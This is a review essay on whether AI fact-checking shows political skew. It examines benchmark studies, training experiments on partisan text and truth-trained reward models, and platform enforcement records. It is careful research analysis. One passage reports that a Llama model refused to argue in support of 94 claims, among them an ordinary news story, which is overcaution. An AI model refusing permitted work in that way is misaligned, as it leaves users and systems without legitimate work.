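The measure behind those very low scores is strict. It treats answering Mostly False instead of False as a complete miss, just like answering True. It also gives no credit for "Not Enough Information", which may be the most justified answer when a model cannot look anything up. Coarser scales produce higher scores. DeVerna and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Hoes and co-authors in which GPT-3 matched PolitiFact nearly 70 percent of the time once the grades were reduced to true and false. However, so few claims in the archive are true that a model that always answered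 "false" might do about as well.

Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50 and GPT-4o mini's by 0.35, but two Google models scored lower with search than their counterparts without it, and they almost never cited a page. GPT-4o linked to PolitiFact's own article on the claim, which contained the answer, in 46 percent of its replies, and GPT-4o mini did so in 44 percent. Finding a published fact-check is a sensible way to answer a user, but the gain is a poor guide to how the same model would handle a claim that nobody has checked yet.

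The sources the GPT models cited were mostly reliable and leaned left. The researchers took reliability scores from NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, and measured political leaning by who had shared each site on Twitter between 2011 and 2022. On that scale, −1 means only Democrats shared the site and +1 means only Republicans did. Citations clustered around −0.3, which is PolitiFact's score, and they still leaned left after the researchers excluded PolitiFact.

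This is weaker evidence than it may appear of political skew, a systematic difference in how a system treats comparable claims from different sides. The scale describes a site's audience, not its content. If Democrats share reliable outlets more often than Republicans do, a system that picked sources purely for reliability would also look left-leaning. DeVerna and colleagues raise that possibility but don't resolve it. They also point out that the tilt could reduce public trust in such systems whatever its cause. That seems right, since a Republican who asks about a Republican senator and gets a reply that cites CNN has an obvious reason to doubt it.

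DeVerna and colleagues also tested the models with what the paper calls curated context. They used an older model, GPT-3.5, to build a database of summaries, one for each PolitiFact article, and gave each model the few that best matched the claim. Scores rose by 233 percent on average, and GPT-4o reached 0.90. The researchers conclude that models are limited mainly by access to the right information and can reason well enough once they have it.

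Their experiment cannot support the second half of that conclusion. Every summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict in brackets, and when a model received six summaries, they included the one for the claim in question 98 percent of the time. The models could score well by finding the matching summary and copying its last few words. The gain does show that models can use a good archive, which would be useful for old claims that keep coming back. Testing whether they can weigh evidence would require repeating the experiment with the verdicts removed.

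### The same facts in different words

Agreement with PolitiFact cannot reveal political skew if PolitiFact has the same skew. One way to avoid this problem is to change a claim's political connotations but not its facts, and see whether the verdict changes. Jakob, Harbecke and colleagues (2025) did this in *PolBiX* with German claims, since a single German compound noun can be politically loaded. For example, they replaced "social contributions" with "mandatory contributions", a term they associated with the right. Two annotators discarded pairs whose factual meaning differed, leaving 930 pairs.

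Six models then judged each claim "True" or "False" three times. GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek R1 and Mistral's Mixtral 8x22B showed no significant political effect. The other three did, but not all in the same direction. OpenAI's o4-mini favoured left-leaning wording on social subjects and right-leaning wording on economic ones. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick leaned left. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B leaned left with a plain prompt, but leaned right on economic claims when instructed to judge objectively.

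The effects were also modest. For Llama 3.3 with the plain prompt, swapping in a rightward word lowered the odds of a "True" verdict by about 20 percent compared with a politically neutral swap. That would reduce a 50 percent chance of a "True" verdict to about 44 percent.

Judgmental words had a more consistent effect. All six models were more likely to reject a claim that used one, such as *Dreckschleudern* ("dirt slingers") for coal-fired power stations. Telling the models to be objective did not remove the effect. A model with no political preference could therefore still disadvantage a party whose supporters write more angrily, by rejecting more of their true claims.

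Some of those rejections may be correct, though. The study's rules treated "government" and "puppet government" as factually equivalent, but they are not. A person who writes that the puppet government raised pensions makes two claims, one about pensions and one about who controls the government, and a careful fact-checker might well refuse to call the sentence true.

The political labels are even less reliable. Five annotators decided whether each swap moved a claim left or right, and their agreement was only 0.22 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. All five scored as libertarian on a political test, and most scored as economically left-wing. GPT-4o mini generated many of the word pairs. Noisy labels make a real skew harder to detect, so the lack of an effect in three models does not show that they are unbiased, and Jakob and colleagues warn against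 reading it that way.

The verdicts depended far more on the model than on the wording. On the unaltered claims, GPT-4o mini answered "True" 76 percent of the time and o4-mini 27 percent, although both models came from the same company. About 62 percent of these claims were true according to their sources. Neither model could look anything up, and the prompt required an answer even when it was hard to decide.

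### How the question shapes the answer

Skew can also enter before the verdict, when a system searches for evidence. In *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, Bakke and Heggelund (2025) studied HerO, a system that prompts a language model to write imaginary fact-checking articles about a claim and then searches for real documents that resemble them. They ran it on 500 claims with Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, and told the model in turn to support each claim, refute it, and write a balanced article.

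The model refused at least once on 94 of the 500 claims when asked to support them, and on two when asked to refute them. Its refusal to argue that 5G causes Covid-19 does little harm, but it also declined to support a story about the Trump administration and the singer Billie Eilish. The instructions also changed which documents the system retrieved. Only 42 percent of the documents retrieved under either prompt appeared under both.

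Yet the prompts had little effect on the verdicts. The supporting prompt raised the share of claims that the system judged "Supported" from 28.4 to 32.4 percent, and the other prompts changed no category by more than a percentage point. HerO's normal prompt led to refusals on only five claims, so the asymmetry matters mainly for systems that gather the case for and the case against separately. If a model's safety training leads it to treat a contested claim as a dangerous falsehood, such a system could build a full case against the claim without gathering anything in its favor.

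HerO could also label the evidence on a claim as conflicting, but it seldom did. Most systems lack this label, which comes closest to describing a contested claim. Without retrieved documents, Llama labelled 47 percent of the claims "Not Enough Evidence". With retrieved documents, the full system labelled 95 percent either supported or refuted and 2.4 percent as having conflicting evidence. Bakke and Heggelund note that HerO was already weak at recognising conflicting evidence.

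People who ask a chatbot about politics often assume an answer in the question. In *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*, Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025) tested how models respond when that assumption is false. Before the 2024 European election, German parties told the Wahl-O-Mat, a public voting-advice tool, whether they agreed with 38 proposals. The researchers turned those positions into direct questions ("Is it true that the party is in favour of this?") and loaded questions that assumed something false, such as whether voters had discovered that the centre-right CDU/CSU wants to replace the euro. The correct answers came from the parties' own statements, so they did not depend on a fact-checker's judgment.

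| Model | Accepted the falsehood | Gave an imprecise answer | Rejected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 41.4% | 20.5% | 38.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 31.3% | 48.1% | 20.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.1% | 25.5% | 10.4% |

Lack of knowledge explains only part of this, because even when GPT-4o had answered every direct version of a question correctly, it rejected the false premise on all three attempts only 53 percent of the time. It also tended to answer yes. It was right on 89.5 percent of direct questions whose correct answer was yes, but on 63.6 percent of those whose correct answer was no. Its verdict on a claim may therefore depend on whether a user asks if the claim is true or if its opposite is true, even when political bias plays no part.

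GPT-4o also rejected falsehoods about the far-right AfD more often than falsehoods about other parties, sometimes even when its direct answers on the subject were unreliable. When its direct answers were all correct, it rejected falsehoods about the AfD most often (57 percent), followed by those about Die Linke, a left-wing party (52 percent). Lachenmaier and colleagues first say the AfD result appears to confirm a left-wing bias, then suggest that the model may instead be more guarded about controversial parties at both ends of the political spectrum.

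The first reading is odd in any case, because the rejected statements were false. If a user assumes that the AfD opposes border controls and the model corrects this, the model has represented the party accurately. GPT-4o served voters worse when they asked loaded questions about the mainstream parties. This difference in treatment could matter in an election, but it is hardly evidence of hostility to the AfD.

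### Judging outlets and articles

In some studies that people cite as evidence about biased fact-checking, the models did something other than judge claims. In *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans*, Neves, Jakob and Schmitt (2026) had three models rate the credibility and political leaning of 27 American and 20 German news outlets. They compared the results with ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website they used as the expert source, and with surveys that reported each political camp's views separately.

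The table gives the correlations for the credibility of the American outlets, where 1 means the same ranking, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse ranking.

| | Experts | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.08 | −0.04 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.81 | 0.36 | −0.05 | −0.24 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.14 | −0.01 |
| Experts | – | 0.72 | 0.77 | −0.47 |

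The models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans, but they were much closer to the experts than to either party. The experts' ratings were themselves far closer to Democrats' views than to Republicans'. Neves and colleagues suggest that the models' apparent political lean may come from following the experts. If so, whether it is a fault depends on whether the experts are right about the outlets, which raises the debate between Uscinski and Amazeen again.

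The models may also have memorised the ratings. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b named Media Bias/Fact Check or AllSides, the source of one of the surveys, in 1.8 percent of its explanations. An outlet's rating also does not establish whether a particular claim is true, because both reliable and disreputable outlets can publish true and false claims.

Zhang, Mao and Cambria (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models*, had four models label news articles "left", "center" or "right". The models made mostly rightward errors on elections, such as calling a left-leaning article right-leaning, and all but GPT-4o mini made mostly leftward errors on race. These results are easy to misquote because the task did not involve checking whether anything in the articles was true.

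This test is difficult to interpret even as a measure of how well models judge ideology. According to the paper, a right-leaning article that a model labeled centrist counted as a leftward error, but a left-leaning article labeled centrist did not count as a rightward error. The results still show that a model's errors can lean left on some subjects and right on others, so a single figure for its overall political lean could hide both.

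### Why opinions are not verdicts

The claim that chatbots lean left comes mostly from a different kind of test, in which researchers ask a model for its political opinions. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) lists several. David Rozado gave eleven political orientation tests to about two dozen models in 2024, and most of their answers fell left of centre. In 2025 Promptfoo, which makes AI-testing software, tested leading models on 2,500 political statements and placed every model left of centre, with Claude Opus 4 the closest to neutral. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) had models vote on real parliamentary motions and found left-leaning or centrist positions and a bias against right-conservative parties.

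These results are consistent enough to take seriously, but they concern political preferences rather than judgments of fact. A person can agree that "the government should raise the minimum wage" and still accept the factual claim that "the last increase eliminated 50,000 jobs." Questionnaires don't test whether a model can also accept facts that count against its preferences.

A model's answers to these questionnaires also depend on the format of the question, according to 2024 work by Paul Röttger and co-authors that Jakob and colleagues cite. The questionnaires were written for people, who usually have settled opinions to report, and a model that must choose between "agree" and "disagree" may have no such opinions.

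Verdict tests also do not show the uniform leftward tilt that the questionnaires would predict. In *PolBiX*, half the models had no detectable political effect, and in one of the others the effect reversed direction when the prompt changed. This is weak evidence against a tilt because the labels are noisy. Still, the claim that models' opinions carry over into their verdicts needs separate evidence, and so far there is very little.

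A model that declines to say how it would vote could still give skewed verdicts if it relied on sources that share one political side's assumptions. The opinion results are best treated as a reason to check verdicts for skew, because people tend to believe claims that suit their politics, and models trained on human writing may have learned the same tendency.

A convincing test would use matched claims that favour different sides, rest on equally strong evidence, and have labels that both sides accept. The German party questions come closest, because the parties supplied the answers. This method works for questions about a party's platform, but not for questions such as the effects of a tax cut, where no party can supply an answer that the others accept.

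### The age of the evidence

None of these tests included a model released in 2026.

| Test | Task | Models, with release dates |
|---|---|---|
| DeVerna and colleagues | Reproduce PolitiFact's grade | 15 models, July 2024 to March 2025 |
| Jakob and colleagues | Judge reworded claims true or false | Mixtral 8x22B (April 2024), GPT-4o mini (July 2024), Llama 3.3 70B (December 2024), DeepSeek R1 (January 2025), o4-mini and Llama 4 Maverick (April 2025) |
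| Bakke and Heggelund | Find evidence and judge claims | Llama 3.1 8B (July 2024) |
| Lachenmaier and colleagues | Answer direct and loaded questions | Llama 3 8B (April 2024), GPT-4o and Mistral 7B v0.3 (May 2024) |
| Neves and colleagues | Rate news outlets | Mixtral 8x7B (December 2023), Llama 3.3 70B (December 2024), gpt-oss-120b (August 2025) |
| Zhang and colleagues | Label articles left, center or right | GPT-4o mini (July 2024), Qwen2.5-7B (September 2024), DeepSeek-V3-0324 (March 2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash (mid-2025) |

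Tests of model verdicts can lag behind current models because publication is slow and because the answers must be kept out of the training data. *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*, published in November 2026, used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, both from 2024, because they were finished before the test claims and their verdicts became public in July 2025. A newer model might have been trained on the verdicts.

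The old scores are therefore a poor estimate of what current models can do. Newer models are better at search and at following evidence, so they would probably match published fact-checks more often. Results that depend on human disagreement should stay valid longer, because no model can agree with both fact-checkers when they disagree. To make sure the answers weren't in a new model's training data, researchers would have to test it on claims that arose after its training ended, and the evidence on those claims is often still incomplete.

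## Training experiments on the source of the skew

Testing finished models can detect a political lean in their verdicts but can't show what caused it, because two models usually differ in their training text, size, human raters and much else. In a training experiment, researchers build several versions of one model, changing a single factor, and compare the results. If everything else stays the same, that factor caused any difference too large to be due to chance.

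Skew could enter at any stage of a model's training. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next or missing word in a huge collection of text, which produces a base model. During post-training, developers adjust the base model so that it follows instructions and gives answers people prefer.

### Detectors trained on partisan text

In an early experiment, Feng, Park and colleagues varied a model's pretraining text (*From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, 2023). They continued pretraining four copies of RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, each on a different collection: left-leaning news, left-leaning Reddit forums, right-leaning news or right-leaning Reddit forums. They then trained every copy on the same 20,690 PolitiFact items to tell true from fake, and tested it on 5,911 others.

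The original RoBERTa had a balanced accuracy of 88.8 percent, the average of its accuracy on true and fake items. The table compares the four partisan versions. Its last two columns show the average scores for items from five left-leaning outlets, such as CNN, and five right-leaning ones, such as Fox.

| Extra training text | All items | Left-leaning outlets | Right-leaning outlets |
|---|---|---|---|
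| Left-leaning news | 88.6 | 87.0 | 91.2 |
| Left-leaning Reddit | 87.8 | 86.8 | 90.8 |
| Right-leaning news | 86.5 | 88.6 | 87.7 |
| Right-leaning Reddit | 86.0 | 87.4 | 91.0 |

Feng and colleagues concluded that the left-trained versions were stricter with misinformation from right-leaning media and missed more from left-leaning media, and that the right-trained versions did the opposite. Two of their examples fit this pattern. Both right-trained versions accepted an item in which Donald Trump said crime was reaching record levels, while both left-trained versions caught it. The reverse happened with a false item about Bernie Sanders and water prices in Flint, Michigan. The original RoBERTa classified both items correctly.

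The averages support that conclusion only weakly. The version trained on right-leaning Reddit did as well on right-leaning outlets as the left-trained versions. On items from NPR, which the study classes as left-leaning, the left-leaning Reddit version scored highest and the right-leaning Reddit version lowest, the reverse of the claimed pattern. Judging by the percentages, some outlets probably supplied fewer than 30 test items, so a single item could move a score by more than three points. Each outlet's score also combines missed falsehoods with true items wrongly flagged, so it can't establish which version was stricter.

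Still, the experiment shows that partisan text can change which claims a detector gets wrong, even when every version is trained on the same labels. Much of this change may not show up in overall accuracy. *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025) found something similar when it prompted newer models to adopt political personas and judge harmful content. Overall accuracy hardly changed, but the models were harsher on attacks against their assigned side than on attacks against its opponents. That study did not train models or have them judge truth, so it does not replicate the experiment.

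### Reward models trained on facts

A reward model scores answers, and developers use its scores to train a language model, so a skew in the scores could spread to a chatbot. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) found that three publicly available reward models gave higher scores to left-leaning statements. Those models had learned from human preferences, which mix truth with helpfulness and tone, so the researchers trained new ones on truth alone.

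They used three sizes of Pythia, an open family of base models, and four datasets. TruthfulQA contains questions that tempt people into common misconceptions, FEVER has facts about people, films and other subjects from Wikipedia, and SciQ covers science. GPT-4 and Gemini wrote the fourth set, of simple statements such as "orangutans are great apes". From each pair of answers, the model learned to score the true one above the false one. Reward models usually convert two scores, r(A) and r(B), into a probability that A is the better answer:

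P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)).

Equal scores give 50 percent, and a gap of one point gives 73 percent.

Fulay and colleagues then scored 13,855 pairs of political statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning on the same topic. The left-leaning statements had the higher average score in 11 of the 12 combinations of three model sizes and four datasets, and the gap was usually larger in larger models. All 12 combinations used the same family of base models and the same political statements, so their results are far from independent.

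The gaps varied by topic. In a regression that pooled the 12 combinations, left-leaning statements scored 0.23 points higher on labor unions and 0.07 higher on climate change. Right-leaning statements scored 0.15 higher on the death penalty and 0.03 higher on taxation. If the formula's assumptions hold, the labor union gap amounts to preferring the left-leaning statement about 56 percent of the time.

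Political content in the training data could have caused the skew, so the researchers searched for political keywords, read the matches, and removed the political items. These made up about 2 percent of TruthfulQA and less than 1 percent of the other sets. The researchers also used GPT-3.5 to check a sample of 1,000 items from each set, which likewise turned up very little political content.

The researchers also tested whether accidental cues in the wording could explain the skew. If false statements in the training data contain "not" more often, and right-leaning statements do too, a model could score the right-leaning ones lower without learning anything about truth. They trained a much simpler model that only counts sequences of up to three words. It reproduced the skew on the machine-written facts, but its results showed no clear relation to the larger models' results on the other three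 sets.

That check would miss subtler patterns in phrasing. Many falsehoods in FEVER are restrictive or negative, such as "Usain Bolt is incapable of competing in sports." One of the right-leaning statements is "Marriage should only be between a man and a woman", while the left-leaning statement paired with it is that LGBTQ+ people should have the same rights as everyone else. A neural model might learn to associate restrictive phrasing with falsehood, whatever the exact words, but it is unknown whether Pythia did.

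### Scores for statements that cannot be false

A larger problem with treating the result as evidence about verdicts is that many of the statements, including the one about marriage, express values. A higher score for one statement in such a pair is not a verdict that the other is false. Some pairs contain factual claims, such as claims about whether clean energy investment creates jobs, but the study did not analyze them separately.

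The left- and right-leaning statements may also differ in quality. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote both sets. When another model, Gemma, classified them, it gave left-leaning statements an 81 percent probability of being liberal on average, but gave right-leaning ones only a 65 percent probability of being conservative. Some right-leaning statements used language more typical of the left. The researchers read random samples and found no statements labeled with the wrong side, which supports the labels but is little evidence of which side's sentences were more natural or persuasive.

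A skewed score also does not have to produce skewed text. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) pushed a model's internal activity in partisan directions before and after alignment training. The internal partisan score moved equally in both versions, but only the version without alignment training produced partisan text.

The experiment also had no control reward models trained on a task unrelated to truth. In *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) trained four language models further on political and nonpolitical datasets, then gave them a political questionnaire. The nonpolitical datasets significantly shifted the scores in 26 of 32 comparisons, and the political ones in 24 of 32. Almost any extra training may therefore move a model's apparent politics. This does not explain why Fulay's models moved so consistently to the left, but it does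 make it risky to attribute that shift to the truth of the training data.

### Four explanations and how to separate them

There are at least four possible sources of a leftward skew, and more than one may be at work.

| Explanation | Result that would favor it |
|---|---|
| Source mix: the pretraining text contains more left-leaning material | Changing the mix, with identical later training, changes the skew |
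| Annotators: the people who rate answers or supply labels lean left | New raters with different politics, judging the same answers, change the skew |
| Wording: models respond to style | Rewriting each position in the other side's style removes or reverses the skew |
| Real correlation: claims from the left are more often accurate | The skew follows the evidence on factual claims and disappears on value statements |

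The mix of sources in the training data is the explanation for the skew with the most evidence. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, classified samples from six training datasets and found more left-leaning than right-leaning documents in all of them. In The Pile, Pythia's training data, the ratio was 2.55 to 1. Across eight policy issues, the positions in the training text correlated strongly with the models' own (0.88 on average), although the correlation for Pythia was lower and not statistically significant. But the pretraining collections were so similar that a model's positions would probably also correlate with those in a collection it wasn't trained on. Establishing the cause requires changing the mix, as Feng and colleagues did on a small scale.

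Other studies also trace political differences to pretraining. Lerner and Yvon (2026), in *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, measured perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns a text lower probability. Ten models assigned lower probability to texts by far-right and nationalist parties than to texts by social democrats, and the pattern was much the same before and after instruction training. If reward models give familiar text higher scores, that alone could raise the scores of left-leaning statements.

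Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, come closest to a controlled test of the question Fulay left open. They trained reward models on identical preference data but from different base models. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, reward models built on Meta's Llama tended to favor words such as "freedom", and those built on Google's Gemma favored "love". More preference data narrowed the difference, but it could persist even after hundreds of thousands of comparisons. The base model clearly affects the reward model's preferences, but freedom and love do not represent opposite political sides, so the study does not explain a leftward skew.

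Post-training seems to add to any skew from pretraining. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) found that base models' policy recommendations already leaned left, but usually less than those of chat models. Ceron and colleagues found the largest imbalance, 6.28 to 1, in a set of example conversations used for post-training.

Annotators could be responsible for some of the skew. *High Risk of Political Bias in Black Box Emotion Inference Models* (2024) reviews evidence that annotators' beliefs about political parties affect how they label political texts. But annotators' opinions are an unlikely explanation for the skew in Fulay's truth-trained models, whose labels concerned facts such as which planet is fourth from the sun. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, found that seven reward models, two of which Fulay and colleagues had also tested, best matched the survey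 answers of less-educated people in the American South. This finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that reward models simply share the views of liberal annotators.

Researchers could test the wording explanation by adapting a method from *Only a Little to the Left* (2025). The paper rewords each political statement and also reverses its meaning, and it does not count a model as biased if the model agrees with both the statement and its opposite. Applying this method to Fulay's pairs, with each position written in several styles, would show how much of the gap comes from the position itself.

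*On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (Hagendorff, 2025) makes the case for a real correlation, arguing that a model trained to be honest and harmless must lean left. On this view, honesty means following the best evidence, which the far right rejects more often on subjects such as climate change and vaccines. Hagendorff cites Fulay's result in support.

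The results do not support well the idea that training on facts favors the side with better evidence. If it did, the gap should be especially wide on climate change, where the science is clear. In the truth-trained models, the gap was much wider on labor unions, and it reversed on the death penalty, which is largely a dispute about values. Hagendorff's argument about harmlessness is stronger because rules against discrimination overlap with progressive values, but it would explain a model's opinions better than its verdicts on facts.

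A skewed classifier would be unfair even if one side does share more falsehoods, as some research on platforms suggests. A model that had learned this correlation could rate a careful conservative economist's claims as less credible than a careful liberal economist's claims backed by equally good evidence.

### Whether the findings hold for newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated either experiment on a leading model from 2026. Outsiders cannot retrain commercial models, so newer evidence comes mostly from testing the opinions that models express. *Large Means Left* (2025) found that larger Llama 2 and Llama 3 models agreed more with left-leaning German parties than smaller ones did, which is consistent with the trend Fulay found. In a large user study, *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) found that the default answers of GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama models on contentious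 issues still leaned liberal.

The nearest recent experiment on verdicts is about social class. In *From Leniency to Suspicion*, AlDahoul and Zaki (2026) gave models PolitiFact claims and changed the poster's occupation, for example from line cook to accountant. Two models started from the same Llama base. The one with Meta's post-training showed no increase in doubt toward people with lower-status jobs, while the one trained with Tülu 3, an openly published recipe, showed an increase of less than one percentage point. To rule out the general drift that Kamal and colleagues observed, AlDahoul and Zaki also measured how training changed reactions to irrelevant details such as star signs, and counted an effect only if it exceeded that drift.

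They ran a similar test on seven commercial models in October 2026, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and none doubted lower-status posters more than higher-status ones. This is not direct evidence about the effect of party. AlDahoul and Zaki cite other audits in which naming a speaker's party did change how models judged identical text. The design could still be adapted to identify which stage of training creates that effect, because it holds the claim and its correct answer fixed.

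## Records of who gets flagged on live platforms

Arguments about whether social media companies treat conservatives unfairly usually rest on enforcement records, which show whose posts a platform flagged and whose accounts it suspended. Unlike most tests of models, these records cover real posts and real penalties. But nobody controls what each side posts or which posts get checked, so a difference in how often each side gets flagged can have several causes.

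### Three causes of the same gap

For each political side, the number of flags is

flags = posts × share of posts checked × share of checked posts judged false.

The share of checked posts judged false depends on how many really are false and on the judge's mistakes. If one side gets more flags per post, the judge may be biased, that side may share more falsehoods, or people may check its posts more often.

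Checking one side's posts more often can create a gap in flags even when both sides post falsehoods at the same rate. Suppose each side posts 10,000 items, 5 percent of them false, and every verdict is correct. If checkers examine a random 20 percent of side A's posts and 10 percent of side B's, side A gets about 100 flags and side B about 50. Comparing flags per checked post would fix this, since the rate is about 5 percent for both. But real checkers tend to pick posts that look doubtful, that many people have seen or that their opponents wrote, so the rate per checked post can mislead too.

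The causes can also work against each other. A platform could be lenient toward the side that shares more falsehoods and still suspend more accounts from that side than from the other.

### Suspensions after the 2020 election

*Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (Mosleh, 2024) describes a study of Twitter suspensions that Mosleh and four co-authors published in Nature. They identified 100,000 users who had shared election hashtags in October 2020 and drew a random sample of 9,000, half of whom had used #Trump2020 and half #VoteBidenHarris2020. By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6 percent of the Trump group and 4.5 percent of the Biden group, a ratio of 4.4.

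To find out whether the groups had behaved differently, the researchers looked at the links each user shared in the month before the election. They chose 60 news sites, the 20 highest-volume sites in each of three categories: mainstream, hyper-partisan and fake. Eight professional fact-checkers rated how trustworthy each site was. Critics could dismiss those ratings as liberally biased, so the researchers also collected ratings from 970 ordinary Americans, balanced between Republicans and Democrats.

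The balanced panel gave fairly high ratings to the conservative New York Post and Daily Mail, as well as to the New York Times, according to *Can Differences in 'Misinformation' Sharing Explain Political Disparities in Social Media Suspensions?* in the libertarian magazine Reason. Sites such as Before It's News were at the bottom. By the panel's ratings, the median Trump-hashtag user shared four times as many links to low-quality sites as the median Biden-hashtag user. Trump-hashtag users also shared far more such links when the researchers counted only Republicans' ratings. That is the most persuasive check in the study, because Republican raters had no obvious reason to mark down sites popular with their own side.

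The researchers then simulated a politically neutral rule, under which every link to a low-quality site carries the same small risk of suspension, whoever shares it. If the risk is 1 percent per link and each link counts independently, a user who shares n such links has

P(suspended) = 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

The chance of suspension is therefore about 10 percent for a user with 10 links and 33 percent for a user with 40. The rule would have suspended 2.41 times as many Trump-hashtag users as Biden-hashtag users when applied to the links people had shared, according to a passage from the paper quoted in Techdirt's *Researchers Confirm*. Using the fact-checkers' ratings gave equivalent results.

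The simulated ratio of 2.41 depends heavily on the risk per link, which the researchers chose. For the two users with 10 and 40 links, the ratio between their chances of suspension is 3.9 at a risk of 0.1 percent, 3.5 at 1 percent and 1.5 at 10 percent. The simulation therefore shows that a neutral rule can produce a large gap, but not how much of Twitter's gap came from one. For the same reason, the difference between 2.41 and the actual ratio of 4.4 doesn't measure the effect of bias.

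As Reason points out, nobody outside Twitter knows why it suspended each account. The researchers also estimated that accounts in the Trump group were more likely to be bots. The nine months included the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol, after which Twitter removed tens of thousands of accounts that promoted the QAnon conspiracy theory. According to a chart caption from the paper, reproduced in Iyer (2024), *New Studies Shed Light on Misinformation, News Consumption, and Content Moderation*, political orientation was "not a unique predictor" of suspension, meaning that it did not predict suspension separately from the other characteristics the researchers measured.

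That finding makes crude partisan targeting less likely, but it does not rule out one-sided rules. A platform that banned falsehoods popular with one side but not those popular with the other could apply its rules equally to everyone and still be unfair. The simulated rule avoids this problem because it covers low-quality sites in general, whereas Twitter's actual rules covered particular subjects.

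Mosleh and his co-authors claim only that unequal suspensions are not evidence of bias one way or the other. They don't say that Twitter was unbiased, though many people who cite them make a broader claim than they do. Rand, a co-author, said the point would be the same if liberals had shared more misinformation and Twitter had suspended more of them. The researchers also distinguish between a platform that treats people differently because of their politics and one whose neutral rule happens to affect one side more. US lawyers call the first disparate treatment and the second disparate impact. The researchers consider the disparate impact justified here because platforms have good reason to reduce misinformation and bots. Anyone who thinks the platform's definition of misinformation is itself partisan will reject that justification.

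The study's timing also matters. Reason observes that Trump supporters were bound to share more claims about a stolen election in 2020, and suggests that Democrats probably shared more dubious explanations of Hillary Clinton's defeat after 2016. The 2020 election is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the researchers found similar patterns in seven other datasets from 2016 to 2023, which included people from 16 countries. They caution that people who share political content online are not typical of the public, and that conservatives may share more misinformation because they see more of it.

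A more basic objection is that the main analysis measured the quality of sites rather than the truth of claims. Users may also link to a false story to mock it, and the panel may have marked down some sites because they were unfamiliar. The researchers can partly answer the objection with another of their datasets, a survey experiment in 16 countries that used specific false claims about Covid-19. Conservatives shared more of them than liberals did. But those claims were unambiguously false, so the survey has no bearing on contested ones.

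### Notes that both camps accepted

Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, answered the objection about sites more directly by studying individual posts. They took 218,382 English-language notes that volunteers had proposed on X's Community Notes between January 2023 and June 2024, each describing a post as misleading, on posts from 39,140 users. They inferred each user's party with two methods based on whom the user followed, and had GPT-4o mini classify the user from recent posts if the methods disagreed or one was unavailable. They kept only users for whom at least two of the three classifications matched.

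The researchers counted a post as misleading only if a note on it earned the status "helpful", which requires agreement between raters who usually disagree (known as bridging). A proposed note wasn't enough, because people also write notes on posts they merely dislike.

| | Posts by Republicans | Posts by Democrats | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all proposed notes | 60.05% | 39.95% | 1.5 |
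| Share of those notes that became helpful | 10.41% | 6.78% | 1.5 |
| Number of helpful notes | 13,658 | 5,911 | 2.3 |

The 2.3 in the last row is the product of the two ratios above it. Volunteers proposed 1.5 times as many notes on Republicans' posts, and those notes were 1.5 times as likely to succeed. The gap depends somewhat on how the researchers identified party. It was 1.7 with one of the two network methods alone and 2.1 with the other.

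Volunteers decide which posts to write about, so the first ratio could reflect where they direct their attention. That explains the second ratio less easily. If volunteers had targeted Republicans on weaker grounds, raters from both camps should have accepted a smaller share of those notes, but they accepted a larger share.

Republicans may have proposed many hopeless notes on prominent Democrats' posts, which would widen the gap, but Joe Biden's posts account for little of it. They attracted 1,011 proposed notes, of which 13 were rated helpful, and leaving them out raises the Democrats' success rate only from 6.78 to about 6.84 percent. The gap also remained after the researchers adjusted for the post's topic and the poster's verified status, number of followers and volume of posts. With those adjustments, the odds of success were 63 percent higher for notes on Republicans' posts, compared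 with 60 percent higher in the raw figures.

The adjustment did not account for the quality of the notes. Volunteers tend to flag their political opponents, so Republicans probably wrote most of the notes on Democrats' posts. If those notes were less well sourced or more hostile, raters would have rejected more of them even when the posts were misleading. The reported success rates therefore depend on both the quality of the notes and the accuracy of the posts, and the two effects can't be separated.

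The researchers first checked whether X simply had more Republicans. They drew 474,394 English posts containing the word "the" from 2014 to November 2024 and estimated each author's party. Republicans' share had grown considerably since Elon Musk bought the company, but Democrats still posted more, so the number of posts can't explain why Republicans got more flags.

That check counts posts rather than views. *Supply vs. Demand in Community-Based Fact-Checking on Social Media* (2026) reviews earlier research that found fact-checking on X concentrates on politics and on high-engagement posts. If Republicans wrote more of the viral posts, their posts would attract more notes even if both sides were equally accurate. A sample weighted by views would have allowed a better comparison.

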